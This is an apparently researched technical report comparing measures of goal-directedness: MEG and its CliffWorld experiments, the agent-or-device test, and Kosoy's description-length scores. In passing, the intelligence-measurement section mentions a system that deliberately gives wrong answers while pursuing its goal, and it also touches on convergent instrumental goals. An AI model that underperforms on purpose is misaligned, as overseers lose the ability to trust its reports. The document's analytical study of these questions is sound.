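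MEG is never negative, because the uniformly random policy is always among the maximum entropy policies. That policy itself scores zero. The maximum score is the sum of ln A over all the decisions, where A is the number of options at each one. A policy reaches it if it is the only best policy for the goal, or the only worst one. Because the maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, raw scores from problems of different sizes are not comparable. The 80 per cent mouse scores 28 per cent of the maximum for its one decision.

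A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If its actions don't change the utility, every policy yields the same amount, and the most random policy chooses actions uniformly at random. The goal-based forecast is then the same as the null model, so it predicts no better, however the system behaves.

### When nobody knows the goal

An observer may suspect that an article recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MEG then takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. The observer can also name only the target variables and allow every utility function over them. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer not getting it, or not care. These three cases are enough because the scale of the utility function doesn't matter.

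The score can miss goal-directedness if the target variables are too narrow. Suppose they include only the mouse's final position. A mouse that always finds the cheese ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so a preference for either side doesn't help predict its moves, and it scores zero. Adding the cheese's location as a target variable raises the score to 0.69, because the utility function can now favour whichever side has the cheese. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score fully measures the goal-directedness of systems that follow instructions only if the target variables include the instruction. A chat model that does whatever its user requests would look aimless if the request were left out.

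The choice of variables also matters when one event leads to another. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be cheddar or mozzarella, and either kind ends the mouse's hunger. This mouse always goes to cheddar but moves at random when the cheese is mozzarella. With hunger as the target variable, the two cheeses are worth the same, so the best forecast gives the mouse a 75 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese, whichever kind it is, and the score is 0.13. With the food eaten as the target variable, a utility function that values only cheddar gives a score of 0.35.

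MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some variables in such a chain block every path between the decisions and a later variable, as the food does here for hunger, the score for the blocking variables is at least as high as the score for the later one. The proof converts any utility function over the later variable into one over the blocking variables, by giving each of their values the average utility that follows from it. Every forecast that the later variable allows is therefore also available from the blocking variables. The mouse's final position does not block every path, because the location of the cheese affects the mouse's choice and also affects its success by a route that bypasses that position.

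The theorem means that an observer doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead. If a system can affect next week only through tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as it is about next week. The result is called "pseudo-terminal goals" because an outcome that an agent wants only as a means can look like something it wants for its own sake. MEG therefore cannot show that the mouse wanted the cheese only to relieve its hunger.

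### How to compute it

For a series of decisions, the calculation uses a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent sees the current state, acts, receives some utility and moves to a next state that depends only on the current state and the action. For each attainable level of expected utility, exactly one maximum entropy policy exists, and an algorithm called *soft value iteration* finds it by working backwards from the end:

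1. At the last step, the value of an action is the utility it is expected to bring.
2. The value of a state is (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × value of the action), summed over the actions available there.
3. One step earlier, the value of an action is its expected immediate utility plus the expected value of the next state.
4. At every step, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its value).

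The formula for the value of a state includes a bonus for having several good options. Suppose one door leads to a room where one move is worth 1.2 and the other is disastrous, and a second door leads to a room where both moves are worth 1. An agent that only wanted the highest payoff would take the first door. With β = 1, the rooms have soft values of 1.2 and 1 + ln 2 = 1.69, so the soft-optimal policy takes the second door 62 per cent of the time. The bonus shrinks as β grows, and at very high β the policy almost always takes the first door.

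A second loop finds the best β. The computer solves for the soft-optimal policy at the current β and compares its expected utility with that of the real policy. It then changes β in proportion to the difference, raising β if the real policy's expected utility is higher and lowering β if it is lower, and repeats. The predictive lead has a single peak as β varies, so this *gradient ascent* reaches the best value. Gleave and Toyer describe the same alternation in the older technique, where an exact solution for the policy is followed by one small step on the weights of the inferred reward.

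The rule for updating β implies, though the paper doesn't spell this out, that two policies with the same expected utility get the same score for that utility function, however differently they behave. This is because the lead is zero at β = 0, and its slope at any other β depends on the real policy only through its expected utility. A mouse that always gets the cheese on the left but only 60 per cent of the time on the right succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall, so it scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on both sides. (If the cheese's location were a target variable, the first mouse would score 0.36.) MEG for a known goal is the gap in entropy between uniform guessing and the most random policy with the same expected utility as the real one.

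When the goal is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the utility function along with β. The utility function can be a neural network whose weights change a little at each step. There may then be several local maxima, and the search may stop at one below the global maximum, so the computed score is a lower bound on the true score.

An observer who has only records of behaviour can estimate the score by averaging over them instead of over the policy's own probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true for a forecast fixed in advance, but choosing β to fit the same records pushes the score up. For example, a mouse that picks its direction by flipping a coin has a true score of zero, but in ten moves it usually won't go each way exactly five times, so its estimated score averages about 0.05 nats. The error shrinks as records accumulate. A neural network used as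 the utility function can fit chance patterns far more closely than β alone can, so it would take many more records to reduce the error.

### The CliffWorld experiments

The trials use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind blows it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. Known-utility scores use this reward function, while unknown-utility scores use a neural network that assigns a utility to each state. Because the network starts from random weights, MacDermott and colleagues ran it several times and report the average and spread.

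In one experiment they widened the goal from one square to as many as four and scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Goal squares | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

If the agent has four moves, a single decision contributes at most 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 decisions. A policy that is optimal for the known reward falls short of this maximum only where several moves are equally good, because the forecast must then divide its probability among them. A wider goal lowers the score because it gives the agent more equally good ways to behave. MacDermott and colleagues interpret this to mean that doing well on a task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when many policies do well on it.

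The paper describes the known-utility score as decreasing as the task becomes easier, but the score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at the last step, and the paper doesn't comment on this. The best β for an optimal policy is infinite, which the algorithm approaches but never reaches, so each score depends somewhat on when the run stopped. The rise could come from this or from a real change in the number of ties.

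The unknown-utility scores stay between 32 and 36 throughout. Even when the goal has four squares, the optimal policy heads for the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. The score reflects the goal that best fits the behaviour, which can be narrower than the goal the designers set.

With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is 34.3, lower than the known-utility score of 37.8. By definition it should be at least as high, because the neural network can represent something very close to the true reward. The search failed to find that utility function even in a grid of 40 squares, so a low score from a similar search in a complex setting would be weak evidence that a system has no goal.

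In the other experiment the agent followed an epsilon-greedy policy, acting at random with probability ε and taking the best move otherwise.

| ε | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

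Both columns fall as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But the known-utility score drops from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 2.4 at ε = 0.1, where the agent still takes the best move at least nine times in ten. If episodes were the same length in both experiments, 2.4 nats is less than 0.09 per decision, under half the score of the 80 per cent mouse.

Some of this may come from a mismatch between two models of error. A soft-optimal agent makes a mistake less often the more utility it would lose, while an epsilon-greedy agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. No single β fits both kinds of mistake. At a high β, the forecast gives a step off the cliff almost no probability and scores very badly each time one happens. At a low β, it predicts the ordinary moves badly. An unknown utility function is more flexible, because the utility lost by each mistake can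 be adjusted to fit the observed behaviour. An observer who knew the best route and the epsilon-greedy rule would have a lead of about 1.04 nats per decision at ε = 0.1, or 75 per cent of the maximum. That is about 28 out of 37.8, and the unknown-utility score of 26.1 is close to it.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies what happens when an observer has the wrong model of how goals lead to actions. The three common models are perfect optimisation, Boltzmann rationality (an action's probability rises exponentially with its value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards) and maximum causal entropy, which MEG uses. None of them describes people accurately. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, if the inferred goal has to rank every policy correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates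 a wrong β but no other error about how actions depend on values. These results concern which goal an observer infers, not how high a score that goal gets. MEG avoids errors in β by fitting it, but systems whose mistakes follow a different pattern are harder to handle.

The mismatch seems too small to explain the whole drop, though. The known-utility score depends only on expected utility, so a score of 2.4 means that some policy earns as much as the epsilon-greedy one while being only 2.4 nats less random than uniform guessing over the entire episode. That is less than two fully determined moves, and a policy that random would seldom reach a goal nine columns away. Either occasional slips next to the cliff wipe out nearly all the reward of an otherwise good policy, or the computation stopped before β reached its best value. Publishing each policy's expected reward would settle the question.

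The small rise from 0.001 to 0.008 at the bottom of the known-utility column may be numerical error. It would also appear if the policy at ε = 0.9 did slightly worse than uniform guessing, because the unsigned score counts that as goal-directedness too.

### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard give several cases that they think break the definition. In one, the mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so they argue that random wandering is indistinguishable from the pursuit of cheese and that "any agent is goal-directed toward anything outside of its influence". The zero-influence result implies the opposite, since every mouse scores zero. They acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all mice are still equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

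When there is no cheese to be had, the score is zero both for a mouse that wants cheese and for one that doesn't. That is a fair result for a measure of evidence, since neither mouse has had a chance to show what it wants. It would be a serious fault only if someone read zero as proof that the mouse was indifferent. A stone that craves cheese also scores zero, but because it has only one possible action, and ln 1 is zero.

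In the black hole case, the mouse is pulled in whichever way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the zero-influence result applies, because it covers diagrams with no causal path from decision to utility, and here one could draw a path through the mouse's movements. But the reasoning behind the proof requires only that every policy earn the same utility, which is true here, so the score is still zero. If the observer counted the side from which the mouse entered the hole as a target variable, a mouse that always entered from the left would score 0.69, but that score would be for a goal about sides, not black holes.

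The definition does not cover two mice that smell the cheese, see each other's decision and choose at the same moment, because each decision is then a cause of the other and the diagram contains a loop. The example is partly at fault, since a mouse cannot react to a choice the other is still making. If each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, the loop disappears. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the mice must model each other's reasoning, which becomes intractable. An observer scoring one mouse can avoid that problem by treating the other mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment.

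The score then depends on the second mouse's policy. Suppose both mice benefit whenever either finds the cheese. If the second mouse always finds it, the first has no influence on the outcome and scores zero, even if it runs to the cheese every time. If the second mouse never moves, the same behaviour scores 0.69. The calculation also has to consider what would happen if the first mouse had a different policy. If the second mouse would change its own policy in response, holding that policy fixed is the wrong way to model those cases.

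Their objection about how finely to describe a goal, which they also illustrate with the tennis player, is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. MEG can distinguish these goals when a more specific description makes a difference to what the mouse does. For example, the score of the mouse that went only for cheddar rose from 0.13 to 0.35 when the target variable distinguished between cheeses. But if every piece of cheese on offer is cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" give the same forecast and the same score, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

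MacDermott and colleagues concede that the choice between a coarse and a fine variable can affect the score, and warn that MEG may be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns. A target that includes the system's own actions makes the score trivial, as it would for a language model scored on its own text. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the measure on this point. In its view, MEG shows that behaviour comes close to maximising some objective, but not that this objective is the agent's own. It also treats the explicit list of candidate objectives as an answer to the worry that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation. This is a good reason to report a score for a named set of goals, but not to treat the best-fitting goal as the one that drives the system.

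Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that another kind of measure might handle cases where a system lacks an ability. Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimate a language model's capabilities, then calculate how well it would do on a task if it used them fully, and compare that with how well it does. A stone has no capabilities to use, so the comparison would show no shortfall. This method measures willingness to use an ability on a known task, so someone must specify the task first.

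### What would change if the world did?

Before MEG, some of the same researchers had proposed a yes-or-no test. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right to find cheese. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore brings the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and choosing left 30 per cent. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and lets the mouse learn this, a real mouse will start choosing left, but a clockwork mouse that can only turn right will not.

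To run the test, the experimenter changes each variable's *mechanism*, the rule linking it to its causes, and checks whether other mechanisms change in response. Here the mouse's decision rule responds to the rule that places the cheese. The experimenter then cuts the mouse's move off from all its effects. If the mouse stops responding, it was responding because of what its move could cause, and the algorithm labels the move a decision. The algorithm labels a variable a utility if the mouse still responds to that variable's mechanism after the experimenter cuts the variable off from its effects. Finding the cheese passes this check, but the mouse's position fails because the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese.

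Under this definition a thermostat is not an agent, since it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. A thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. A language model with fixed weights is a less clear case, because its policy takes text as input and the prompt can include the information that its actions now have different effects.

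The agent-or-device test has been criticised for looking only at what a system does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. MEG is open to the same criticism. If an observer treats the rock's size as a decision among ten possible sizes, of which only one blocks the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. The clockwork mouse also gets its maximum score, 0.69 nats, because it always makes the single best choice.

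MacDermott and colleagues also criticize the earlier test because it requires someone to mark certain variables as mechanisms, with no rule for which ones qualify. The same causal model of the mouse contains an agent only if those variables are marked. The test also does not measure degrees of goal-directedness, and nobody has a practical way to run it on a complex system. Its guarantee of a correct answer assumes, among other things, that agents always respond optimally to each change. When two agents share a goal, such as a person and a robot that assists them, the algorithm is known to wrongly treat their decisions as those of a single agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables. For example, if the true utility is missing from the diagram, the algorithm labels the causes of that utility as utilities instead.

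MEG could borrow the main idea of the test, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest when they propose applying MEG to a system under intervention. How one combines the results would matter. Scoring each world separately would not distinguish the clockwork mouse from one that adapts. When the cheese is usually on the left, turning right is the worst choice, and the clockwork mouse's unsigned score is again 0.69, with a negative β instead of a positive one. If one utility function and one β must cover both worlds, weighted equally, its score falls to zero because it gets the cheese half the time, as often as a coin-flipper, while a mouse that adapts still scores 0.69.

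Without such interventions, MEG measures a policy only in the situations the policy encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore have very different scores. Suppose they differ only in their first choice, which takes one into a maze with cheese at the end and the other into an empty room. Only the policy that enters the maze will produce any evidence of a goal. A utility function can also predict behavior well in the observed situations because it happens to correlate with the system's real goal there, but predict poorly elsewhere.

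Interventions need more access than an observer usually has. Even the basic algorithm cannot run on observations alone, because it requires trying out the soft-optimal policies in the environment and recording the results. For a chat model, that means finding out how people would respond to replies that the model doesn't give. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent must see the full state of its environment, maximise its utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. The paper concludes that language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

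## How can the length of a description measure goal-directedness?

MEG does not penalize complicated goals. In the CliffWorld trials, the unknown utility function was a neural network, and the score did not depend on how many numbers it takes to write that network down. A third family of measures does penalize complexity, in bits of description length. In its ideal form, the penalty is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the goal, K(U), which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that computes the utility function U. MacDermott and colleagues describe the agent-or-device test in a related way, as placing a Solomonoff prior on utility functions, which halves a goal's weight for every extra bit.

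### Tables and goals

*Goals and short descriptions*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), begins with two programs that make the same moves in tic-tac-toe. One searches ahead for the best move, and the other follows a *lookup table*, a list with one move for every position. If the winning conditions changed, the searching program would still win but the table would not. The post proposes that the programs also differ in how long a description each one needs.

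In a maze of 1,000 cells with four possible moves in each, a table listing the move for every cell takes 2,000 bits, or two per cell. Most tables can't be described in much less, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. A policy that heads for the exit is an exception. Given the map, a program can rebuild its table from a reward function (+1 at the exit, a small penalty elsewhere) and a general procedure for finding the best policy for any reward. In a maze of a million cells, the table grows to two million bits, while the goal description stays the same length.

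Someone could contrive a reward function even for a patternless table of actions, but it would be about as long as the table. On this proposal, a policy looks goal-directed if a short reward function generates it, however large the environment.

A reader objected that low complexity can't be sufficient, since a policy that always takes action A is extremely simple and nobody would call it goal-directed. The post's author agreed, mainly because such a system does nothing to make sure it can still take action A when something gets in the way. Another commenter suggested excluding goals that concern only the system's own output, which the author found useful for distinguishing such cases. MEG needs the same restriction when it leaves actions out of the target variables. With description length, the restriction would exclude "take action A" as a goal, but the policy would still have a short description,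 so description length alone can't measure goal-directedness.

The post also compares a program that picks the best item from a list with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of the same ranking. The two programs have descriptions of almost the same length. The author concludes that they have the same goal but differ in how "directed" they are. That seems right, and it means the length of a goal's description can't measure how strongly a system pursues that goal.

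### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, compares the length of the goal with the length of the shortest program that achieves it equally well. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ0 ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g

The prior ζ represents the beliefs that the observer attributes to the system, as probabilities for each observation after each possible history. E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of π if those beliefs are right. The utility U is a sum of rewards, each between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less. The condition selects every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, and the inequality requires all of them to have long descriptions.

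On the right-hand side, K(U) is the penalty for the goal and D_KL(ζ0 ‖ ζ) is the penalty for the beliefs. The second term is the *relative entropy* between the Solomonoff prior ζ0 and the attributed prior ζ, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is zero if ζ equals ζ0. It is infinite if ζ assigns zero probability to something that has positive probability under ζ0, so the observer can't attribute complete certainty to the system.

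Suppose the goal takes 50 bits to describe and the beliefs take 150. If the shortest program that does as well as the system takes 1,000 bits, the system's score for that goal and those beliefs is 800. Its overall score is the highest over all pairs of goal and beliefs.

The constant-action policy is no longer a problem. No policy can score more than its own length K(π), because every policy does at least as well as itself, and "always take action A" takes only a few bits to describe.

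Counting the description length of the utility function against the score deals with the triviality problem. In the comments, a reader raised the contrived reward function that rewards doing exactly what the policy does, which takes only a few bits more to describe than the policy. Kosoy replied that this reward therefore gives a score of about zero. A high score requires a policy with a much longer description than the goal that justifies it. The reader then asked how that could happen, since any compression of the reward function would also compress the policy. That is true of the contrived reward, which contains the policy, but not of "win at chess", because getting from that goal to good moves takes a lot of computation.

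An observer could also try to encode the policy in the beliefs, by supposing that the system expects disaster if it ever does anything else. Kosoy intends the penalty on the prior to prevent this, but as written it appears to have a gap. Suppose the policy is a patternless table of 1,000 binary moves, and the prior gives probability 1/4 to ζ0 and 3/4 to a world that gives utility only if the first 1,000 moves match the table. No event is more than four times as probable under ζ0 as under this mixture, so the penalty is at most 2 bits. If we ignore discounting, following the table gives an expected utility of at least 3/4 of the maximum, while departing from it gives at most 1/4. Any program that does as well must therefore contain practically the whole table, and the table would score nearly 1,000 bits. The same example would refute Kosoy's conjecture that a random process is unlikely to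 produce a high score.

Counting the length of the program that computes the prior solves this problem, because a program for the strange world would have to contain the table. But it causes another, which Kosoy had noticed from the start.

### Why computation time has to count

A short program can run a very long computation. "Go through all the policies and follow the best one for U, given ζ" completely describes an optimal policy. Its length is K(U) + K(ζ) + c, where c is a constant for the search routine. If the score subtracts K(U) and K(ζ), no policy can score more than c, however hard its goal is to achieve.

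In the comments on *Goals and short descriptions*, one commenter asked how to measure the complexity of a program like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess player. The commenter gave illustrative sizes of 100 bytes for the code that checks for checkmate, 50,000 for the code that trains the player, and 1 billion for the trained network. The post had argued that the description of an ideal learning procedure doesn't grow with the board, so a player for a larger board doesn't need a longer description. The commenter guessed that this meant the complexity was 50,000 bytes, since a program could spend a year on training and then run the result, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. It also can't distinguish a player that searches during the game from one that reacts at once, because with unlimited time a program could train the second to copy the first. The commenter had been thinking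 about the algorithm that runs while the player acts, and concluded that the objection didn't apply to the post.

It does apply to any score that is meant to register how difficult a goal is. Kosoy's first version of the definition therefore used a broader complexity measure, C, in place of K. It treats a policy as a circuit that a program writes out, and adds up five costs:

- the length of the program
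- the size of the circuit, which stands for the time needed to act
- the memory needed to act
- the time the program takes to write the circuit, which stands for training time
- the memory it needs to do so

Each term has a weight, and the two times enter as logarithms, so searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to the total as storing an n-bit answer.

Suppose a safe opens with a code of 200 binary digits. The rule for checking a code takes 50 bits to write and about 2^10 steps to run. The goal "safe open" takes 10 bits to write, and a loop that tries every code takes 20 bits. Suppose also that no method finds the code faster than trying them all.

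| | Length only (bits) | Length plus log of time (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Program that stores the code | 200 | 200 |
| Program that tries every code | 80 | 290 |
| Cheapest program that opens the safe | 80 | 200 |
| Charge for the rule and the goal | 60 | 70 |
| Score | 20 | 130 |

The second column ignores the few steps it takes to print a stored code. If the score counts only length, it equals the length of the loop and would stay at 20 even if the code had 400 digits. Once the score includes time, the longer code would raise it from 130 to 330. The score must also count training time, because otherwise a program could try every code in advance and write out a small, fast circuit that enters the right one.

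The weights given to time and memory still strongly affect the score. Suppose that a complete search of chess has to follow 10^120 lines of play, a common rough estimate. The logarithm of that number is about 399 bits. If time has a weight of 1 and memory a weight of 0, searching the whole game adds only about 399 bits to the length of a short program. No chess player, however strong, could then score more than about 399 bits plus the length of the search routine, and the billion bytes of AlphaZero's network would not affect its score. A time weight of 10 would allow a score roughly ten times as high. Kosoy notes that raising the weights can lower a score by no more than a constant, but gives no rule for setting them.

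She later found that the version with K is nontrivial even without a penalty on computation time. The observer can attribute the Solomonoff prior without incurring her penalty on beliefs, and no program can plan perfectly against that prior. The argument about the short search program therefore fails, and only an uncomputable policy can get an infinite score.

### From a score to a goal

Kosoy wants the definition for a protocol that is supposed to make an AI learn its user's values and act on them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview of her research, describes this protocol, first called PreDCA and later Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would have to infer a person's utility function from their behaviour, even though people are far from perfect optimisers.

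For this purpose the score takes a simpler form, which *Finding Goals in the World Model* sets out. The observer fixes the prior over worlds ζ and a way of drawing policies at random, ξ. The score of policy π for a goal U is

g(π | U) = −log₂ (probability that a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as π)

If one random policy in 1,000 does as well, the score g is about 10 bits. The weight of a utility function U as an explanation of the person is proportional to 2^(g − K(U)), so each bit of score makes up for one bit of complexity in the goal. According to the post, a person's mistakes will probably lower g instead of adding odd exceptions to U, because exceptions take extra bits to describe. The right exchange rate is probably not one to one, according to the same post, and would have to be found by experiment.

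One reader worried that a long enough record would defeat the length penalty, because the best explanation of a person would be a utility function that rewards acting exactly like a copy of that person's brain. Whether this happens depends on ξ. Suppose someone makes 1,000 binary choices that a 200-bit program can reproduce. If ξ is coin-flipping, only one policy in 2^1000 matches all the choices, so the copying goal has a net weight of 1,000 − 200 = 800 bits. This exceeds the net weight of a genuine 20-bit goal that one random policy in 2^600 achieves as well as the person does, which is 600 − 20 = 580 bits.

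Now suppose ξ assigns each program probability 2^(−length), as the Solomonoff prior does. The person's program has probability 2^(−200), so no goal can have a g above 200, and the copying goal nets nothing. If the programs that serve the genuine goal at least as well as the person have a total probability of 2^(−150), that goal nets 130 bits and scores higher. The worry therefore applies when ξ is coin-flipping but not when it is based on program length, which is closer to Kosoy's original definition.

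Even a high score may not identify a single goal. Kosoy had hoped to prove that a sufficiently intelligent policy has an essentially unique utility function, and she made a formal conjecture about recovering it. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could change the function far away from what the policy does. Kosoy answered that "the conjecture as stated is obviously false". If we assign zero utility to everything that follows an action the policy never takes, the policy is still optimal for the new function, which takes only a few more bits to describe. The two functions disagree about situations that the system avoids, and this may matter if the system ends up in one by accident.

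*measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* works in the opposite order and doesn't use description lengths. It proposes measuring intelligence first, by how well a system tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, such as gathering energy, which help with almost any final goal. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would score alike. The observer then compares systems with equal scores and asks whether the remaining differences in their behaviour look like differences in final goals. They may not, since a mouse's brain, for example, may contain learned values for situations and no utility function.

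This avoids guessing a goal before measuring anything, but it leaves out systems with unusual goals. A system that wanted to stop existing as soon as possible would get a low score even if it were very good at achieving that. A commenter also objected that gathering resources makes sense only over several turns, while a system can be intelligent in a single turn. The post's author replied that long-running cases matter more, but agreed that a measure for single answers would also be useful. A system that deliberately gives wrong answers scores badly on accuracy, though it may be pursuing its goal perfectly.

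### Which language, and who could compute it?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for playing chess, a chess program takes a few bits. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one to the other, so Kosoy's score also changes by at most a constant. She contrasts this with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, which defines intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That measure averages over environments with weights that depend on the language. In some languages, the top scorer does the same thing forever, because the weights favor environments where any other action leads to an inescapable hell.

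The constant added by changing the description language can be ignored only if the scores are much larger than it. "Go to the side with the cheese" is one of four deterministic rules for the mouse, so picking it out takes 2 bits, while a program that translates between languages takes far more. A change of language could therefore create or remove a score of a few bits, or even a few hundred. Kosoy accepts that the idea becomes precise only as the complexities grow without limit.

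The score also depends on the concepts the observer uses to state a goal. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* describes an observer who knows only Newtonian physics and watches a system whose goal is simple in quantum terms. To this observer, the system seems to have strong and peculiar preferences for certain arrangements of matter, which happen to be quantum computers. The goal would take many bits to describe in Newtonian terms, so a score that penalizes description length would be too low.

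Nobody can compute K exactly, because a shorter program might still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. But the length of any program that does the job is an upper limit on K. A score can't exceed K(π), so the size of a compressed copy of a system is an upper limit on its score. Showing that a score is high is much harder, because it requires proving that no short program does as well. The search for an unknown goal in MEG has the opposite weakness, since it gives only a lower limit.

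Limiting time and memory makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits to check. One of the open problems Kosoy lists is how much computation it takes to evaluate g, even when the policy's full program is known.

One can approximate the random-policy version by drawing many policies and counting how many do as well. A million draws can measure scores up to about 20 bits, but a score of 100 bits would need about 10^30 draws, so the method is impractical for high-scoring systems. A commenter on *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposed a score that is easier to estimate from data. It adds the number of bits a system can predict of its next input to the number of bits its actions control in its surroundings, then subtracts penalties for memory and for surprises. This score measures capability, but it doesn't show what the system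 uses its control for.

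## Do the three measures agree about a simple system?

The three measures mostly disagree. For a mouse that goes to the cheese on all twenty trials, MEG gives the highest possible score, the agent-or-device test gives a probability of agency of 0.85, and a compression score is about zero. The reason is easier to see with all three scores in the same unit.

### Scores as savings in a code

Any forecast can be used as a code. If a forecast gives an event probability p, someone who shares the forecast can record the event in −ln p nats, so less likely events need longer codes. For this reason, *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) treats prediction and compression as essentially the same thing. It also describes the usual way to choose between explanations, the minimum description length principle. For each explanation, one adds its length to the length of whatever it fails to predict, then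 chooses the explanation with the smallest total. If the explanation for a mouse's path is "it wants the cheese", the mouse's wrong turns are the part it fails to predict.

On this reading, a score of goal-directedness measures how much shorter the description of the behaviour becomes when it uses a goal. MacDermott and colleagues come close to this view when they interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Orseau and colleagues note that the negative logarithms in their results can be read as complexities. The difference in complexity between their two mixtures is then the reduction in length, which Bayes' rule turns into a probability. Kosoy's score is defined as a difference between lengths, but it uses the shortest program that does at least as well as the mouse, rather than a description of the mouse's own record.

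| | Agent-or-device test | MEG | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-free description | Mixture of devices | Uniform random choice | Shortest program that does as well |
| Price of a goal | Minus the logarithm of its prior weight | Nothing | Its length |
| Imperfect pursuit | Epsilon-greedy, averaged over every mistake rate | Soft-optimal, with the best β chosen afterwards | Not modelled; only the result counts |

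### Twenty trials

The calculation below is this report's own and uses only the published formulas. The cheese is on the left in ten trials and on the right in ten, and the mouse sees where the cheese is before moving left or right. A device has one rule for each cheese position, and each rule has its own unknown mistake rate. The agent mixture contains a single goal, getting the cheese.

The compression score needs a language for describing rules and goals. With two positions and two moves there are four deterministic rules (go to the cheese, go away from it, always left, always right), so naming one takes 2 bits. Suppose there are also four goals (getting the cheese, avoiding it, being on the left, being on the right), so naming a goal takes 2 bits as well. The term for beliefs in Kosoy's score is zero here by assumption, and computation time hardly matters because all the rules are trivial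 to follow.

**The reliable mouse** goes to the cheese every time.

1. Coin-flipping gives its record a probability of 1/2^20, or a length of 20 ln 2 = 13.86 nats. A soft-optimal forecast with infinite β gives the record probability 1, which is a length of zero. MEG is the difference, 13.9 nats.
2. The device mixture gives probability 1/11 to ten identical moves in one context. There are two contexts, so the whole record has probability 1/121, or 4.80 nats.
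3. The goal forecast has one mistake rate to learn over all twenty trials, and gives the record 1/21, or 3.04 nats.
4. The probability of agency is (1/21) / (1/21 + 1/121) = 121/142 = 0.85.
5. The shortest program that does as well is "go to the cheese", at 2 bits. The goal also takes 2 bits, so the compression score is zero.

**The 80 per cent mouse** gets the cheese eight times out of ten on each side.

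1. Each move saves 0.193 nats relative to coin-flipping, so MEG is 20 × 0.193 = 3.9 nats.
2. Ten moves with two mistakes have a probability of 1/(11 × 45) = 1/495 under the device mixture. For both sides together, that is 1/245,025.
3. Sixteen good moves out of twenty have a probability of 1/(21 × 4,845) = 1/101,745 under the goal forecast.
4. The probability of agency is 245,025 / (245,025 + 101,745) = 0.71.
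5. "Go to the cheese" does better than this mouse and still takes only 2 bits, so the compression score is again zero.

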